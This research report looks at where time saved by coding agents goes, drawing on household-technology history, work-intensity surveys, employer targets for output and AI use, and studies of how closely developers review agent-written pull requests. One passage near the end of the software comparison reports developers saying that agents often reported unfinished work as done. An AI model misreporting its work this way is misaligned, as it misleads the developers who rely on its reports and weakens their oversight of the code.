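Later research mostly supports Cowan on the first half of the twentieth century. Ramey (2008), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*, used time diaries kept by thousands of American women. She estimates that housewives did 58 hours of housework a week in 1900 and 52 in 1965, although electricity, running water and appliances spread mostly before 1950. Changes in education and in the number and age of children could explain the whole six-hour drop.

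Housewives' hours then fell by about eight a week between 1965 and 1975, mostly in cooking, washing up and caring for clothes. Ramey wonders whether ready meals, dishwashers and polyester saved more time than washing machines and vacuum cleaners had, though she also mentions the contraceptive pill and the women's movement as possible reasons for the fall. If polyester did save more time, it may be because polyester shirts need no ironing, which removes a task instead of speeding it up.

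Some of the work also moved to other people. Between 1900 and 2005, women aged 18 to 64 went from doing 47 hours of housework a week to 29, partly because more of them had paid jobs, while men's weekly housework rose by 13 hours. Across the whole population, including children and older people, housework per person rose by about two hours a week.

Estimates of how much work a technology saves depend on whose hours researchers count. The economist Stanley Lebergott estimated that housewives' work fell by about 42 hours a week between 1900 and 1966. Ramey traced part of this overestimate to a survey of 60 fairly prosperous Pennsylvania families from 1912 to 1914. The housewives did 56 hours of housework a week, and servants and relatives did another 46, but Lebergott used figures for the whole household. Comparing a whole team's hours before coding agents with one developer's hours afterwards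 would be the same mistake.

Ramey also uses a simple model to show that better machines needn't reduce housework. A household produces meals and clean clothes from appliances (*K*) and hours of housework (*N*):

home output = [θ*K*^ρ + (1 − θ)*N*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here θ is the weight on appliances, and 1/(1 − ρ) is the elasticity of substitution, the measure Demirer and colleagues used for code and review. If the elasticity is above 1, cheaper appliances shift people's time from housework to paid work. At exactly 1 the balance stays the same. Below 1 time shifts toward housework, because appliances can't replace much human effort. When they make clean clothes cheaper, the household wants more clean clothes, and each load still takes somebody's time. Demirer and colleagues' estimate for software was well below 1, but their model doesn't include a household choosing how to spend its time.

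Machines may have removed much of the drudgery even where they saved no time, so the same hours could have been less of a burden. Higher standards also had some value. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that housewives cleaned more because they had learned that a clean home and nutritious food could keep their families healthy.

### Computerized workplaces

Green (2002), in *Why Has Work Effort Become More Intense?*, suggests that much recent technology is "effort-biased", meaning that it raises the output of people who work hard more than that of people who don't. Employers then have more reason to demand or reward effort. In a call centre, for example, software gives an operator a new call as soon as the last one ends. An operator who can work without pauses handles many more calls than before, while one who needs a minute to recover after each call gains much less. The software also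 measures how fast each operator works.

Green, an economist, used British surveys of workers and managers. In interviews, the share of private-sector workers who strongly agreed that their job required them to work very hard rose from 32% in 1992 to 38% in 1997. In the public sector, it rose from 32% to 44%. In a separate 1998 survey of managers at 1,934 workplaces, 40% said effort had gone up a lot over the previous five years and 37% said it had gone up a little.

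Managers were more likely to report that employees were working harder if they had brought in new technology, reorganized the work or made it easier to move employees between tasks. Green estimated that without any of these changes, effort would have gone up a lot in 23% of small workplaces instead of 40%, and in 26% of large workplaces instead of 44%. The decline of unions made almost no difference in these years, though unions had already lost much of their power by 1993.

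These estimates assume that the changes caused the extra effort. A manager under pressure to cut costs might have bought new software and also demanded harder work. Managers and workers' representatives at the same workplace agreed only weakly about how much effort had changed (a rank correlation of 0.10). Because Green counted reorganization as technological change, his figures don't isolate the effect of computers.

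Work can also become less intense again. Green, Davies and colleagues report in *Is the Job Quality Gender Gap Narrowing?* that in 1992, 21% of British men had to work at high speed for at least three-quarters of the time. The share reached 44% in 2017 but fell to 37% by 2024. Workplaces didn't become less computerized after 2017, so technology can't be the only thing that affects how fast people work.

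Coding agents seem to be effort-biased in Green's sense. A developer who fills the waits by running several agents gets far more done than one who rests while an agent runs, but she has few pauses left. Unlike workers in the call centre, she may be the one who decides to fill the gaps.

### Email on the phone

People can also create the pressure themselves without noticing. Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates (2013), in *The Autonomy Paradox*, studied professionals who used mobile devices for work email. In the short term, the devices gave them flexibility, peace of mind and control over their communication. But as more people answered at all hours, everyone came to expect it, and disconnecting became harder.

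A lawyer might use her device to answer a client at nine in the evening because she will sleep better with the question settled. The client then comes to expect evening replies, so a colleague who waits until morning looks slow and soon starts replying in the evening too. Each reply is sensible, but together they take away the free evenings that made the device attractive. If the lawyer alone stops, she will look slow and the expectation will remain.

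*CrackBerries*, an early report on this research by Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates, drew on 69 interviews, mostly at a venture capital firm and a law firm. Users associated the devices with less stress and more control. They also expected others to read a message within hours and felt growing pressure to be available themselves, but didn't connect that pressure with their own use.

The same device can have the opposite effect in another group. In *Understanding the BlackBerry*, Mazmanian followed the lawyers and travelling sales staff of one footwear and clothing company for more than three years after they received BlackBerrys. The lawyers came to feel constrained by constant access, while the sales staff gained autonomy and personal time. In *Avoiding the Trap of Constant Connectivity*, Mazmanian (2013) suggests that the sales staff avoided this constraint because they shared an understanding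 that people used email in different ways. In such a group, an evening message creates little expectation about when others should reply.

These studies didn't measure hours, so they explain how such a norm forms but not how much work it adds. Ranganathan and Ye saw similar early steps at the company they observed, where people came to expect faster work from one another.

### Who controls the pace

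Harry Braverman, a socialist publisher, thought managers played a much larger role. Links' *The raw material of exploitation* explains that in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), he drew on his own working life and on Marx to argue that employers reorganized work to control workers as well as costs. They used scientific management, in which managers study a job, plan it in detail and leave workers to carry out the steps.

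Machinery can build this division into the job. With a numerically controlled machine tool, someone in an office writes a program that specifies the cuts, and a machinist loads the metal and watches. The programmer makes the judgements the machinist used to make, and the machine sets the pace of the machinist's remaining work. According to *Continuity and Change in Labor Process Analysis*, Braverman's book appealed to a sense that work looked ever safer, cleaner and more automated but was really less skilled, more controlled and more intensive.

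Critics replied that managers have other ways to get people to work hard, which vary between countries and periods. They also thought Braverman neglected how workers experience their jobs. The sociologist Michael Burawoy, who had worked as a machine operator, described how his workmates turned output quotas into a game and pushed themselves to win it. Braverman's defenders say some of this criticism misreads him. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that he rejected the simple claim that capitalism makes all work steadily less skilled. *Introduction* (Anderson, Ling and Brophy, 2026), an openly Marxist essay, argues that his approach still helps explain newer forms of managerial control, including automation through AI.

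British surveys support Braverman on control but not on skill. Green and Davies's team found that the share of jobs requiring a degree rose from 29% in 2001 to 46% in 2024, while the share of workers with a great deal of influence over how they did their tasks fell from 46% to 39%. Employers may have started asking for degrees the work doesn't need, but *Are Skill Requirements Still Rising?*, by Davies, Felstead and colleagues, reports that fewer workers have skills that don't match their jobs. These trends don't show what part technology played.

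A developer who delegates to an agent keeps the planning and gives up the execution, which is in some ways the reverse of what happened to Braverman's machinist. A junior engineer who passes a manager's instructions on to Claude Code is much closer to the machinist.

### Why paid hours fell anyway

Most workers in rich countries ended up working far fewer hours a year. In the 12 countries covered by DataHub's *Working Hours*, annual hours per worker had roughly halved by 2000, to between 1,340 and 1,840. Shorter days, the two-day weekend, paid leave and public holidays all contributed. In the United States, according to Our World in Data's *working more than ever*, an eight-hour day and a five-day week were typical by 1940, and later reductions came largely from holidays, leave and earlier retirement.

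Many jobs also became physically lighter as machines took over digging, lifting and carrying. More recently, the share of British men who said their work put their health or safety at risk fell from 38% in 2001 to 21% in 2024, and changes in the mix of industries explain less than a quarter of the fall. Women's reported risk was already lower and hardly changed.

Technology made shorter hours affordable by raising how much people could produce in an hour. As hourly wages rise, a worker can earn the same income in less time, but she also loses more pay for each hour she takes off. Higher wages can therefore lead people to work either less or more. Historically, people seem to have taken part of the gain as time off and a larger part as income.

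A single factory worker could rarely make that choice, because a mill that ran ten hours a day needed its workers there the whole time. Unions could bargain for a shorter day for everyone, and laws could prevent employers with long hours from undercutting those that had agreed to shorter ones. From 1940, US law required many employers to pay time and a half beyond 40 hours a week, which made long weeks expensive.

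Historians disagree about how much these laws achieved. Huberman (2004), in *Working Hours of the World Unite?*, found that countries' legal, labour and political histories shaped their working hours between 1870 and 1913. He and Chris Minns were later more sceptical of government policy as a way to shorten hours in countries such as the United States and Australia. Henning (2019), in *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, uses the history of New Zealand to dispute their methods and conclusions.

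Leisure also grew less than working hours fell. Ramey and Francis, in *A Century of Work and Leisure*, found that extra time in school offset 70% of the decline in Americans' hours of paid work. They averaged over the whole population, so the offset partly reflects teenagers who went to school instead of work. This change was better for the teenagers but didn't shorten their parents' working week.

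### Keynes's 15-hour week

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people in advanced economies would be four to eight times better off and might work 15 hours a week. He was about right on productivity. NBER's *Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America* reports that output per hour in the United States rose eightfold during the twentieth century.

Suppose Americans worked 60 hours a week in 1900. At eight times the productivity, a 15-hour week would produce twice as much as that 60-hour week did, and a 40-hour week more than five times as much. Keynes's 15-hour week was therefore possible, but only for people content with much less than their neighbours who worked full time.

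Keynes expected people to satisfy their basic needs and then lose interest in earning more. He recognized that the desire to be better off than others might have no limit, but he seems to have underestimated both that desire and the appeal of things that didn't exist in 1930. The gains were also unequal, and many low-paid workers can't live on the pay from a 15-hour week.

Employers had reasons of their own to keep the working week long. Hiring and training cost about as much for someone who works 15 hours as for someone who works 40. This applies strongly to software, where two half-time developers must both learn the code base and then spend time keeping each other informed. Economists haven't settled which of these reasons mattered most.

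### Where saved time goes in software work

Together, these cases suggest some conditions that determined what happened to the time machines saved. Developers meet some of them.

| Saved time became | When | In software work |
|---|---|---|
| Leisure | Workers could afford it, had a right to it and took it at the same time as others | High pay, but little protection from long hours in many jobs |
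| More output | Employers or workers wanted more, and could fill the gaps in the day | Far more pull requests, with a much smaller rise in active days |
| Higher standards | Nobody had agreed what was good enough | More tests and tidying are possible, but researchers have hardly measured them |
| Another person's work | Helpers left, or the work moved to someone whose time nobody counted | Engineers repair code that colleagues made with AI |

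The conditions for more output are the easiest to observe. Most teams have a long list of changes they would make if they had time, and at the company He and colleagues studied, developers mostly fitted the extra pull requests into the same days. There is also some sign that demand is limited, since the number of new phone apps roughly doubled without attracting more ratings in total, though a company can keep adding features for some time after customers stop noticing them.

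The conditions for developers to gain leisure are weaker. Many earn enough to work less, but in the United States most well-paid salaried developers have no right to overtime pay, and few belong to a union. An extra evening of work therefore costs their employer nothing directly. A developer with a fixed salary also can't turn a saved hour into time off unless her employer agrees or doesn't notice. Freelancers who charge a fixed price per project can keep the time they save.

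Cowan's account of work concentrating on one person fits coding agents less well. At the company that Ranganathan and Ye observed, designers and product managers started coding, so the work spread to more people. Cowan's account would fit better if employers cut testers or junior developers and left the remaining engineers to do their work with agents.

Unlike household machines, coding agents can misreport their work. Many of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said that agents often reported unfinished work as done. A closer parallel is industrial automation, where the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that machines leave people with the difficult job of supervising them. Laundry also has to be done again every week, while the online shop needs its date filter only once. This should make development work easier to finish, but every new feature adds to the code that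 someone must maintain.

Agents are also changing much faster than appliances did. They may take over some of the reviewing and coordination that now fill the time they save, much as polyester may have reduced the need for ironing. Housewives' weekly hours barely changed for half a century and then fell by eight within ten years, so a year or two in which developers fill their saved time with more work is weak evidence of what their hours will be in the long run.

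Housewives also had no employer to set them targets, though family and neighbours could make them feel that their homes should be cleaner. Developers' employers can set targets, as the company that He and colleagues studied did.

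## Do employers raise output expectations when agents arrive?

Some employers raise output expectations when agents arrive, and many developers say that AI has brought higher expectations. But much of the evidence is anecdotal, and no study seems to have recorded employers' targets before and after agents arrived, so it isn't clear how common or large these increases are.

Even without a target, a developer may also feel pressure to produce more because she notices that her colleagues are finishing more or realizes that she could do more herself. A manager can withdraw a target but can't easily stop people from comparing themselves with one another.

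### Targets for output

The clearest example of a formal target is from the company He and colleagues studied, where the chief technology officer wanted twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. An engineer can meet that target in the same hours only if agents halve her time per pull request. If they cut that time by 30%, she has to work 40% longer to meet it.

Engineering leaders more often name training than higher productivity expectations as AI's main effect on their approach to engineering talent. In a 2026 survey by LeadDev, which publishes and runs conferences for engineering leaders, 49% chose training existing engineers to work with AI, and 18% chose higher productivity expectations, the second most common answer. Respondents seem to have picked one answer each, so the share who had raised expectations at all could be well above 18%. Some employers are also collecting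 numbers that could later become targets. About 22% of respondents said their organization tracked the weekly time saved per developer, and another 27% said it was considering this.

The large before-and-after studies do not report what managers asked for. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, and reported on output, code review and employment. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers' coding, testing and reviewing before and after they began working with agents.

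Data like Chen and Stratton's might still provide an answer, because they include entries from Jira, an issue tracker. If managers began assigning more tasks per engineer soon after agents arrived, before output rose, that would be good evidence that agents had raised expectations. If assignments rose only after output did, managers were probably responding to the increase.

Chen and Stratton found that agents made coding more productive, but output didn't rise to match because reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A manager who bases a target on how fast agents write code will therefore ask for more than the team can deliver.

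### Targets for using AI

Employers also set targets for how much people use AI. Kant, who writes a Substack newsletter, reports second-hand that Meta wanted most of its engineers to have AI generate more than half of their committed code by mid-2026. An engineer could meet such a target without finishing more changes than before.

Some employers also rank staff by their AI use. Finlayson (2026) criticizes such "tokenmaxxing leaderboards" in a TechRadar opinion piece, *AI success depends on business outcomes, not usage vanity metrics*. Tokenmaxxing means deliberately increasing one's token use. An engineer could climb such a ranking by having an agent read the whole code base for a change that doesn't require it, such as renaming a button.

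The most detailed evidence on this kind of pressure is a survey of 1,000 developers in five countries by Adaptavist, a company that sells software and consulting to development teams. Sugue (2026), in *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure*, reports these results:

| What developers said | Share |
|---|---|
| AI expectations mean they have to do more with fewer resources | 60% |
| AI use is becoming a formal performance metric | 58% |
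| They use AI more than necessary to meet their organization's expectations | 52% |
| Their employer judges them on how much they use AI, not on the quality of their work | 47% |
| They worry about losing their job if they don't use AI | 37% |

These are developers' impressions of what their employers want, and the employers might describe it differently. The 60% figure also combines two claims, that people have to do more with less and that AI is the reason. Sugue opens with the stronger claim that half of developers use AI mainly to show managers they are adopting it, but someone can use AI more than necessary and still use it mainly because it helps. Adaptavist concludes that companies should stop measuring adoption and improve developers' working conditions, advice that is close to what it sells. In November, Hale (2026) reported in *'AI is changing what it means to be a software developer'*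 on a study in which developers used AI to keep managers happy. It was probably the same survey.

Some of the pressure to do more with less predates agents. Scientific American notes that AI often arrived after years of layoffs, along with an expectation that the remaining staff would make up the difference. In LeadDev's surveys, 44% of respondents reported layoffs and 50% reported hiring freezes in 2024, compared with 33% and 35% in 2026. A developer who took over a departed colleague's work in 2024 may now have an agent to help, but her manager may also treat the agent as a reason not to hire a replacement.

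### Pressure without a target

In 2026 Bloomberg described a "productivity panic" among technology executives and engineers. SiliconANGLE's *Is a backlash brewing?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,400 employees and senior leaders by Writer, which sells an AI agent platform. Nearly 40% of the chief executives surveyed said their company's AI strategy caused them a "high or crippling" amount of stress. They may pass some of that pressure on to employees, but the survey doesn't establish that they do.

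Engineers can also feel behind because of what other engineers say publicly. *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026) reported in February 2026 that software engineers at major technology companies said they had stopped writing code. People who announce this probably gain the most from agents, so a developer who compares herself with them will underestimate how well she is doing.

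At work, developers can compare themselves with colleagues more precisely, because everyone can see who merged what. If one person at the online shop starts merging 16 changes a week, colleagues who merge ten may feel slow even if the manager never mentions it. Ranganathan and Ye saw colleagues come to expect faster work from one another, and some developers told Wu and colleagues in a survey that other people's productivity with agents made them doubt their own way of working. Nobody has measured how much extra work such comparisons cause.

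Ranganathan and Ye observed employees taking on new tasks without being asked, partly because AI made the tasks feel possible. At the company He and colleagues studied, a formal target can't fully explain the extra weekend work, because AI adopters did more of it than colleagues with the same target.

### The ratchet effect

When this quarter's output becomes next quarter's target, workers have a reason to hide what they can do. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

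Suppose the developer at the online shop has a target of ten changes a week, and an agent cuts her time per change from 4 hours to 2.5. If she delivers 16 changes a week in the first quarter, she beats her target and perhaps earns a bonus. Her employer then raises the target to 16, which takes her 40 hours a week to meet. If she had kept delivering ten, she would have needed only 25 hours. By revealing her new speed, she loses 585 hours of free or unhurried time over the remaining 39 weeks of the year.

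A company could make the rule gentler by closing only part of the gap each quarter:

new target = old target + λ × (output − old target)

Here λ is a fraction between 0 and 1. If λ is 1/2, one extra change now raises the next target by 1/2, the one after by 1/4, then by 1/8 and so on. These increases add up to one change, as they do for any other λ. If the developer's bonus depends on how far she beats the target, she gains credit for one change now and loses the same amount later. Extra effort brings her bonus forward without increasing it, unless she changes jobs before the higher targets cancel the gain.

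In *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952), the sociologist Donald Roy described how workers responded to this incentive in an American machine shop where he operated a drill in 1944 and 1945. The company paid by the piece, with a guaranteed minimum hourly wage. On easy jobs the machinists could have earned well over $1.25 an hour, but they stopped at about that level because they expected the company to cut the rate for any job that looked too profitable. One predicted that if he turned in enough work to earn $1.50 an hour, the methods department would retime the job the next day. On jobs where they had little hope of beating the minimum, they slowed down, since they would get the guaranteed wage anyway.

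The machinists' ceiling worked because nearly everyone kept to it. A developer who holds back alone will look slow next to colleagues who don't, and the code base records her output. She also has more to gain than a machinist did from looking fast, which could bring her a promotion or a better job elsewhere. The ratchet effect is therefore probably weaker among developers than in Roy's shop, and weakest where people fear for their jobs.

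Anecdotal evidence suggests that some workers hide their gains from AI. Bordoloi (2026), in *Indians Using AI For Faster, Better Work*, describes people in India who use AI at work without telling their bosses, and asks whether companies will learn to reward efficiency instead of punishing it. The article isn't specific to developers, and people may hide AI use for other reasons, such as a company ban.

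A target for AI use has the opposite effect, because it gives people a reason to exaggerate how much they use AI. A company that sets both kinds of target could record a lot of AI use but little visible gain in output, and wrongly conclude that the tools don't work.

### Yegge's AI vampire

In February 2026 the programmer Steve Yegge published *The AI Vampire*, an essay about who benefits when AI makes a programmer faster. He imagines a programmer who becomes ten times as productive as the only person at a company using AI. If the programmer works a full day, the employer gets almost all the benefit, and the programmer gets much the same pay, resentful colleagues and exhaustion. If the programmer does only as much as before, most of the day is free, but a company where everyone did this would lose to its competitors. Yegge wants people to settle somewhere in between.

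For the developer at the online shop, the surplus is 15 hours a week:

| Who keeps the surplus | Changes a week | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| The employer | 16 | 40 |
| Each keeps half | 13 | 32.5 |
| The developer | 10 | 25 |

According to the invented effort figures used earlier, a week of 13 changes with an agent takes slightly less mental effort than a week of ten by hand. If the employer and the developer split the surplus evenly, the employer would get 30% more output and the developer would get most of a day off without being more tired.

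Yegge also argues that agents make overwork easy because they are fast and fun to use, but that keeping up with them is a strain. According to O'Reilly's *Burnout and Cognitive Debt*, he recommends programming with agents for no more than four or five hours a day. The article's writer says this account of burnout matches what friends have reported, but jokes that most developers spend at most 20% of their time, or about an hour and a half a day, writing code. Those developers would already be within the limit, unless they also use agents for research and planning.

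The argument is a thought experiment supported by personal experience, and it assumes that pay stays roughly fixed. If agents make good engineers much more valuable, competition for them might force employers to share the gains through higher salaries. Engineers could instead lose bargaining power if agents make coding skills less scarce.

### Who can say no

Desikan argues that the answer to Yegge's question depends on an engineer's place in the labour hierarchy. Simon Willison chooses his own hours and projects, so he can stop when his agents have worn him out. A junior engineer who passes a manager's instructions on to an agent has much less say over when to stop. Location matters too, because offshore engineers in cities such as Bangalore have relied on global demand for cheap code, which agents can now supply. An engineer whose client could switch to an agent can't easily refuse extra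 work.

Desikan also warns that the best-known accounts of AI in software come from the companies selling the tools and the engineers with the most to gain. The essay draws on engineers' own writing, conversations with friends and former colleagues, and more than four million posts and comments on Hacker News and Reddit, though Desikan acknowledges that Hacker News leans toward founders and senior people. These sources show how engineers describe their work, but they can't establish how much more any group is working.

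Hindustan Times' *Bengaluru techie says AI has turned 5 tasks into 20-25* (2026) reports on a developer who said that "nothing is enough" for employers any more. If the tasks stayed the same size, an agent would have to cut the time per task by 75% to 80% to keep the developer's hours the same. If it only halved the time per task, the work would take two to two and a half times as long as before. But this is one person's claim, and the new tasks may be smaller.

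Surveys don't show pressure falling mainly on junior developers. In Adaptavist's survey, 52% of early-career developers said AI expectations had made them more anxious about their long-term careers, compared with 57% of experienced ones. Hale's headline mentions only junior workers' fears, so if it refers to the same survey, the headline is misleading about who is worried.

LeadDev's results are more mixed:

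| Role | Working more hours than a year earlier (2025 → 2026) | Emotionally drained at least weekly (2025 → 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | 31% → 35% | 39% → 49% |
| Advanced engineers | 28% → 53% | 46% → 45% |
| Tech leads | 48% → 44% | 46% → 39% |
| Managers of engineers | 38% → 44% | 49% → 48% |
| Chief technology officers | 52% → 46% | 24% → 54% |

Advanced engineers became much more likely to report longer hours, but not exhaustion. Among software engineers, who are generally less senior, reports of exhaustion rose more than reports of longer hours. This could mean that longer hours are easier to bear when people have more control over their work, which would support Desikan. But respondents weren't asked whether AI was the cause, and the large jump among chief technology officers suggests that some groups are small.

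Surveys of working developers also leave out people who couldn't get a job. In LeadDev's survey, 84% of respondents thought AI would make it harder for junior developers to enter and advance in the profession. If employers use agents instead of hiring juniors, much of the harm to juniors won't appear in figures on hours or exhaustion.

### The employer's case

Employers mostly buy agents to get more done. *AI Was Supposed to Save Us Time* (Adarsh, 2026) reports that Meta's chief technology officer said AI's productivity gains mean more time to work, not time off. Uber seems to take a similar view, as its account of AI's impact focused on how much output had increased, according to *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026).

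Agents can also be expensive. In *Programmer "Productivity"*, DeLong quotes a Financial Times column reporting that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in one quarter. Uber also built nearly a dozen internal systems to deal with code from agents, as Orosz notes, and those took engineers' time.

Suppose a developer costs the online shop $4,000 a week and her agents cost another $400. (The figures are invented.)

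| | Changes a week | Total cost | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 10 | $4,000 | $400 |
| With agents, same output | 10 | $4,400 | $440 |
| With agents, break-even | 11 | $4,400 | $400 |
| With agents, same hours | 16 | $4,400 | $275 |

If the developer keeps all the saved time, each change costs the shop 10% more than before. The shop therefore has a good reason to expect some extra output, but it breaks even at 11 changes, which take her 27.5 hours. The cost of the agents alone doesn't justify a target of 16.

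Competition could justify a higher target. If a competitor gets 16 changes a week from each developer, it can add features faster or spend less on developers, and a company that stays at 11 may lose customers. But once every company delivers 16, none has an advantage, and customers get much of the benefit. A single employer can't easily lower its target while its competitors keep theirs, just as one lawyer couldn't get her evenings back by ignoring email while her colleagues kept answering.

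The gain from a high target also depends on the value of the extra changes. Based on METR's survey of technical workers, an extra task might be worth 20% to 50% of an old one. The six extra changes would then be worth between 1.2 and 3 old ones, so the shop's cost for the same value would fall by only 2% to 15%, even though its cost per change fell by 31%. That saving could disappear if colleagues have to spend much longer reviewing the extra changes.

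## How carefully do developers check code written by agents?

Developers often merge agents' code without visible review by anyone else, and some reviewers approve more of it, with fewer review comments, as they gain experience with it. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because developers can read code without leaving a public record, and better code needs fewer comments. Review has declined in some places where workloads have grown, but no study has established that the extra work caused the decline.

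### The Fable 5 suspension

Some of the most recent evidence on how carefully developers check agents' code comes from *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), which tested whether developers finish more work with a better model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of coding tasks. The users didn't choose the timing, so Hua could compare the same people with and without the better model.

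Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in those three days and a control group of 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Some pull requests written with Claude Code include a line naming the model, which is how Hua knew who had used what. Hua then fitted this equation to the pull requests:

*Y* = developer effect + day effect + β₀·*P0* + β₁·*P1* + β₃·*P3* + error

*Y* is 1 for a request merged within seven days and 0 otherwise. The developer effect accounts for lasting differences between people, and the day effect accounts for changes that affected everyone on the same day. *P0*, *P1* and *P3* mark Fable 5 users' requests from before the release, the first three days, and after access returned. The suspension period is the baseline, so the effect of having access is the average of β₁ and β₃.

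The seven-day merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 (interval −1.4 to +4.3), so access may have had no effect. Developers with access didn't use Fable 5 for every request. Adjusting for this, Hua estimates a gain of 2.7 points for requests that did use it (−2.6 to +8.0). Merge rates didn't rise after five ordinary model upgrades (−0.9 points, −1.9 to +0.2).

One possible reason is that developers merge almost everything. Fable 5 users' merge rate was already 93% before the release, which left little room for better code to raise it. But Hua suspects that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. Automated checks, which don't depend on how carefully a person reads the code, support this. The share of pull requests that failed a test, build or other check hardly changed after the upgrades (+0.3 percentage points).

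Developers sometimes merge requests that have failed a check, though. Around the upgrades, about 16% of requests had at least one failed check, but only about 6% were still unmerged after a week. So by a rough calculation, at least 10% of all requests failed a check and were merged within a week. Developers may have fixed some of these problems before merging, and some failures may have been unrelated to the change.

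Hua also looked at who merged 2,019 of the pull requests, which came from 194 developers. Authors merged 95% of these themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening a request to merging it was under half an hour.

### What a self-merge reveals

These numbers suggest that a second person rarely checked the code, but often the developer was working alone. About two thirds of the Fable 5 users' requests before the release were in their own repositories. Someone who builds an app alone has no colleague to review her changes, but the developer at the online shop would be skipping a colleague's review by merging without one.

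By design, about half the requests in Hua's sample came from people with no public role in the project, who would seem to need someone else's approval. But in this group too, authors had merged 94% of the merged requests themselves. GitHub doesn't make all permissions public, so many of these apparent outsiders were probably insiders. The sample therefore provides little evidence about what happens when an outsider sends agent-written code to a project.

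Developers may also have read the code before they opened the pull requests. The half hour counts only the time after a request is opened, so if a developer reads every line in her editor, opens a request and merges it a minute later, GitHub's record looks the same as if she had read nothing. The data also come only from public repositories, while much paid work happens in private ones, where companies can require a colleague's approval.

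Other people more often review or comment on agents' code in better-known projects. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) covers 33,596 agent pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, in repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars. Of these, 24.2% received a formal review, and 39.7% received a review or comment from an account other than the author's. The second figure may overstate independent checking because some agents open requests under their own accounts, so the other account could belong to the developer who launched the agent.

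*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) seems to contradict this. In its sample of projects with agent pull requests, the median project merged almost nothing without review in any month, and the share of agents' requests that got no review was falling. The two samples differ, and so do the counting methods. To take invented numbers, suppose nine projects each merge ten requests and review all of them, while a tenth merges 910 and reviews none. The median project reviews every request, but 91% of all requests are merged without review. So most projects may review agents' code even if most agent-written code gets no review.

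Projects that skip reviews seem to choose which ones to skip. Among these projects, 69% of agents' requests that changed tests were merged without review, compared with 41% of those that reorganized existing code and 25% of bug fixes. For human-written requests, the rate ranged only from 8% to 14%. A bad test is less likely to harm customers directly than a bad bug fix, so developers seem to be prioritizing riskier changes rather than neglecting review, though they still reviewed human-written code more often.

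### Do reviewers become more lenient?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people's reviews change as they see more agent-written code. It covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests on GitHub in 2025, and compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in reviewers' first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last tenth.

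The reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient with everyone, because the approval rate for human-written requests in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The agents' requests didn't get smaller either.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, meaning that people stop looking closely after many good experiences. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most (a correlation of −0.556). But the same pattern would appear if agents' code got better, because reviewers who find fewer faults approve more and comment less. They had no measure of code quality, and acknowledge that all the agents they focused on received updates in 2025.

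The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. The researchers think reviewers had longer queues and spent less time reading. But GitHub records only when a request was opened and when the review arrived, so the wait doesn't measure how long reviewers spent reading the code.

Lighter review could be reasonable if agents' code is no worse than people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with as many merged ones from humans, all from popular Python projects up to November 2025. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human ones to introduce bugs, or less likely. But this result covers only accepted code. In the wider data, 23% of agents' pull requests were closed without being merged, and review may have kept out the agents' worst code.

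Awan (2026) tested for automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. The study compared 669 agent users from 103 repositories with a control group of 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. After agents arrived, reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Reviews in the control repositories changed in the same way, so Awan attributes the decline to wider changes in software development. Developers' testing improved on all three of the study's measures after agents arrived, and their pull request descriptions became 77% longer.

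The control group may have used AI too, because a repository with no visible agent activity can still contain AI-written code. Hua found that about 22% of merged pull requests whose commits named a Claude model did not credit Claude in the description. Developers in the control repositories may also have used autocomplete or chatbots, which often leave no public trace.

Undisclosed use would shrink the measured effect:

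measured effect = true effect × (1 − share of the control group affected)

Suppose agents make reviews 20% less detailed and nothing else changes. If half the control group also works with undisclosed agent code, that group's reviews become 10% less detailed on average, and the measured effect is only 10 percentage points. If the whole control group does, the measured effect is zero, and the decline looks like a general trend.

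Awan found differences in testing and descriptions, so the two groups can't have been using agents in exactly the same way. But agents can write tests and long descriptions, so these improvements may not mean that developers took more care. Undisclosed chatbot use might also change how someone reviews code without lengthening any pull request. The study is good evidence against blaming agents for every decline in review, but it can't rule out that AI caused part of the decline in both groups.

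### What developers say they check

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 52% of developers said they carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code. When asked how, 63% said they compared the output with the requirements and 56% said they inspected the changed lines. Fewer said they relied on automated tests (38%) or another developer (21%). Surveys can cover code reading that GitHub doesn't record, but developers may exaggerate how careful they are.

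Few developers seem to review agents' code the same way as other code. Only 7% reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI-written code roughly as they did other pull requests, and 57% paid more attention to whether the changes were unnecessarily large or complex. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents' output. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

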